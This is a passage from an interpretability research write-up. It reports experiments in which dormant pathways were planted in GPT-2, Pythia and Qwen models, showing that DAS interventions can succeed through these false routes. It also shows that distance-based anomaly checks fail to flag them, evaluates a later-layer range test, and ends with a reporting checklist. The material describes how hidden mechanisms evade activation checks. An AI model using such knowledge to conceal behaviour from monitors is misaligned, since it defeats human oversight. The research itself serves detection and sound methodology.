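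where $\tilde x$ is the input to the MLP and $u$ is a direction in it. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any prompt in their dataset. Every unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model behaves exactly as before. If an intervention pushes the activation past the threshold, the unit fires and can change the answer.

Four versions differ in what the units do when they fire. In the first three, the units write to the output as new units, drive one existing neuron, or spread their effect over 64 existing neurons. Each of these gives at least one unit or neuron a value it does not have on natural inputs. The fourth version, which Liu and Chen call in-range, spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

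To test whether an intervention relied on the pathway, they reran it with the pathway switched off. They call a success pathway-dominated if the pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer.

#### What DAS did with them

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained a planted pathway. For the three versions with individually unusual values, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which the pathway dominated. The last two columns cover the gender task and a restricted form of DAS that could not use the 32 principal components with the most variance or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model.

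| Model | Gender, dominated | Agreement, dominated | Restricted DAS succeeds | Of these, dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

On the gender task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes depended mainly on a planted pathway that the model never uses on the dataset's prompts. DAS finds whichever pathway changes the answer most easily. On agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, it mostly did not use the planted pathway. It also rarely used the in-range version for gender, and only 6 to 25 per cent of successes depended mainly on that version.

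The restricted search was meant to have no access to the genuine signal, but it still succeeded on some examples, and nearly all of its successes on the gender task were false. The restriction worked less well on the agreement task. In the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16 to 24 per cent of agreement examples, and planted pathways dominated only 20 to 51 per cent of these successes. The genuine information about number probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

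These results confirm in four models that DAS can reach a high score through a false route. The earlier experiment on name order had not quite shown this. The results do not establish how often it happens, because Liu and Chen put the false routes in the models and made them strong.

#### Why distance is a poor warning

Researchers often check whether a swapped activation is unusual by measuring its distance from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested whether these distances separate false successes from genuine ones. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

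Neither the distance to the nearest natural activation nor a measure based on the local shape of the natural activations scored above 0.62 on any task. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that false successes lay closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push may be enough to trigger a pathway, while changing the answer by the natural route often takes a larger move. If so, keeping swaps close to natural activations does not protect against this kind of error.

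Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, gave inconsistent results, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this distance in a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during training on human preferences. The library treats an unusual activation with a large effect as potentially harmful. Given Liu and Chen's evidence, researchers should not assume an activation is safe just because it passes such a check.

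#### A test in the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative examines the neurons after the swap. For every later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the swap while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. If $m$ is the model's preference for the new answer after the swap, and $m'$ is the preference after the same swap with restricted neurons, the hidden-pathway contribution is

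$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m-m')\big)}{\text{median size of the preference on natural prompts}}$$

For example, suppose the model typically prefers the right pronoun by 4 logits. After a swap, it prefers "she" by 5 logits, but when the neurons are also restricted, it prefers "he" by 1. The restriction has removed 6 logits, so the score is 6/4, or 1.5. If the swap had only moved the activation in directions that later layers ignore, the score would be 0.

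The test does not require labels showing which successes are false. On the three versions with unusual individual values, it scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying false successes in every model. These scores are partly a result of the setup, because the test is designed to detect exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted, and they treat these versions as a sanity check.

The test works poorly on the in-range pathway. No neuron leaves its range, so the restriction has little to remove, and the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant first moves each layer's activation towards combinations of values that occur on natural prompts. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but for gender it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, which is close to guessing.

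The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention or other tokens. Later layers may compensate for the restriction, as they do for a removal, which makes the score less exact.

#### Training DAS to avoid them

To prevent false successes in GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty to DAS that grows as later MLP activations move away from their values on natural prompts with the intended answer. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, so DAS had found the natural route instead.

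The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but planted pathways still dominated 92 to 100 per cent of its remaining successes. A penalty can steer a search towards a genuine variable if the search can reach one, but otherwise the search may still return a false one.

#### Models without planted pathways

In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted a success as suspicious if its hidden-pathway contribution was above 1. Swapping the whole activation, adding the average difference between two groups, and ordinary DAS almost never produced suspicious successes, with a share of at most 0.8 per cent for every method, model and task.

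Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with one principal component and the original DAS direction excluded, the search still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes was suspicious, which suggests that it had found more of the genuine signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of successes on the agreement task and 12 to 14 per cent on the gender task were suspicious. All the suspicious successes occurred at the last token of the prompt. Liu and Chen cannot confirm that they are false without a planted pathway to switch off.

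Given the low counts, ordinary swaps on these tasks seldom rely on neurons outside their natural range, but they could rely on unusual combinations of in-range values, which the threshold would probably miss. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of false successes that involved unusual individual values, but at most 2.6 per cent of those whose individual values were all in range.

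#### The missing test of dictionaries

Liu and Chen did not test a search restricted to a dictionary. Their benchmark would suit such a search well, because the planted pathway lies after the site of the swap and leaves the activations there unchanged. A dictionary trained on the original model therefore still fits the modified model.

The experiment would run four searches on the same pairs: DAS, a mask over neurons, a mask over latents, and a search that learns new directions among the latents. A mask over a frozen random dictionary would show whether any protection against spurious results comes from the learned directions or just from having a fixed list. For each search, the researcher would count genuine successes, false successes and failures separately. The share of false successes alone would be misleading, since a search that rarely succeeds also produces few false successes.

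If restricting the search to whole latents protects against spurious results, the mask should keep most of DAS's genuine successes and lose most of its false ones. The search that learns mixtures of latents should do about as badly as DAS. The researcher could then exclude the latents that carry the variable in the unmodified model and search again. This search should fail, but restricted DAS often appeared to succeed.

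The experiment could easily turn out against dictionaries. Liu and Chen aimed half of their planted units at directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and a swap can activate these units just by overshooting. A mask that swaps dozens of latents might overshoot too, even though each latent takes a natural value. The planted units are also silent only on the benchmark's prompts. If other text activates them, the dictionary may have learned latents that write along the directions these units respond to. The experiment should therefore include several dictionary widths and several limits on mask size.

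### A reporting checklist

A report that a dictionary's latents carry a causal variable should include:

- **The pairs.** How the researchers drew the base and source inputs, how many distinct items the pairs contain, and which inputs they excluded.
- **The search.** Every layer, token, dictionary and seed they tried, the data they used to choose among them, and whether they kept the error term.
- **The score.** Cause and Iso separately on new pairs, with an interval, next to the scores for swapping nothing and for swapping the whole activation.
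- **The controls.** The same search over neurons, with DAS, in frozen random dictionaries, and for a variable that the model certainly lacks.
- **The repetition.** The result in a dictionary from another seed and, if possible, another family.
- **The removal.** The damage from removing the selected latents on natural prompts, compared with random sets of similar strength, and any allowance for later layers that compensate.
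- **The route.** Whether the swaps push later neurons outside their natural range, and which planted pathways the same test detects in that model.
- **The claim.** Whether the researchers conclude that the latents can control the answer or that the model uses them to reach it. High interchange accuracy supports only the first conclusion.
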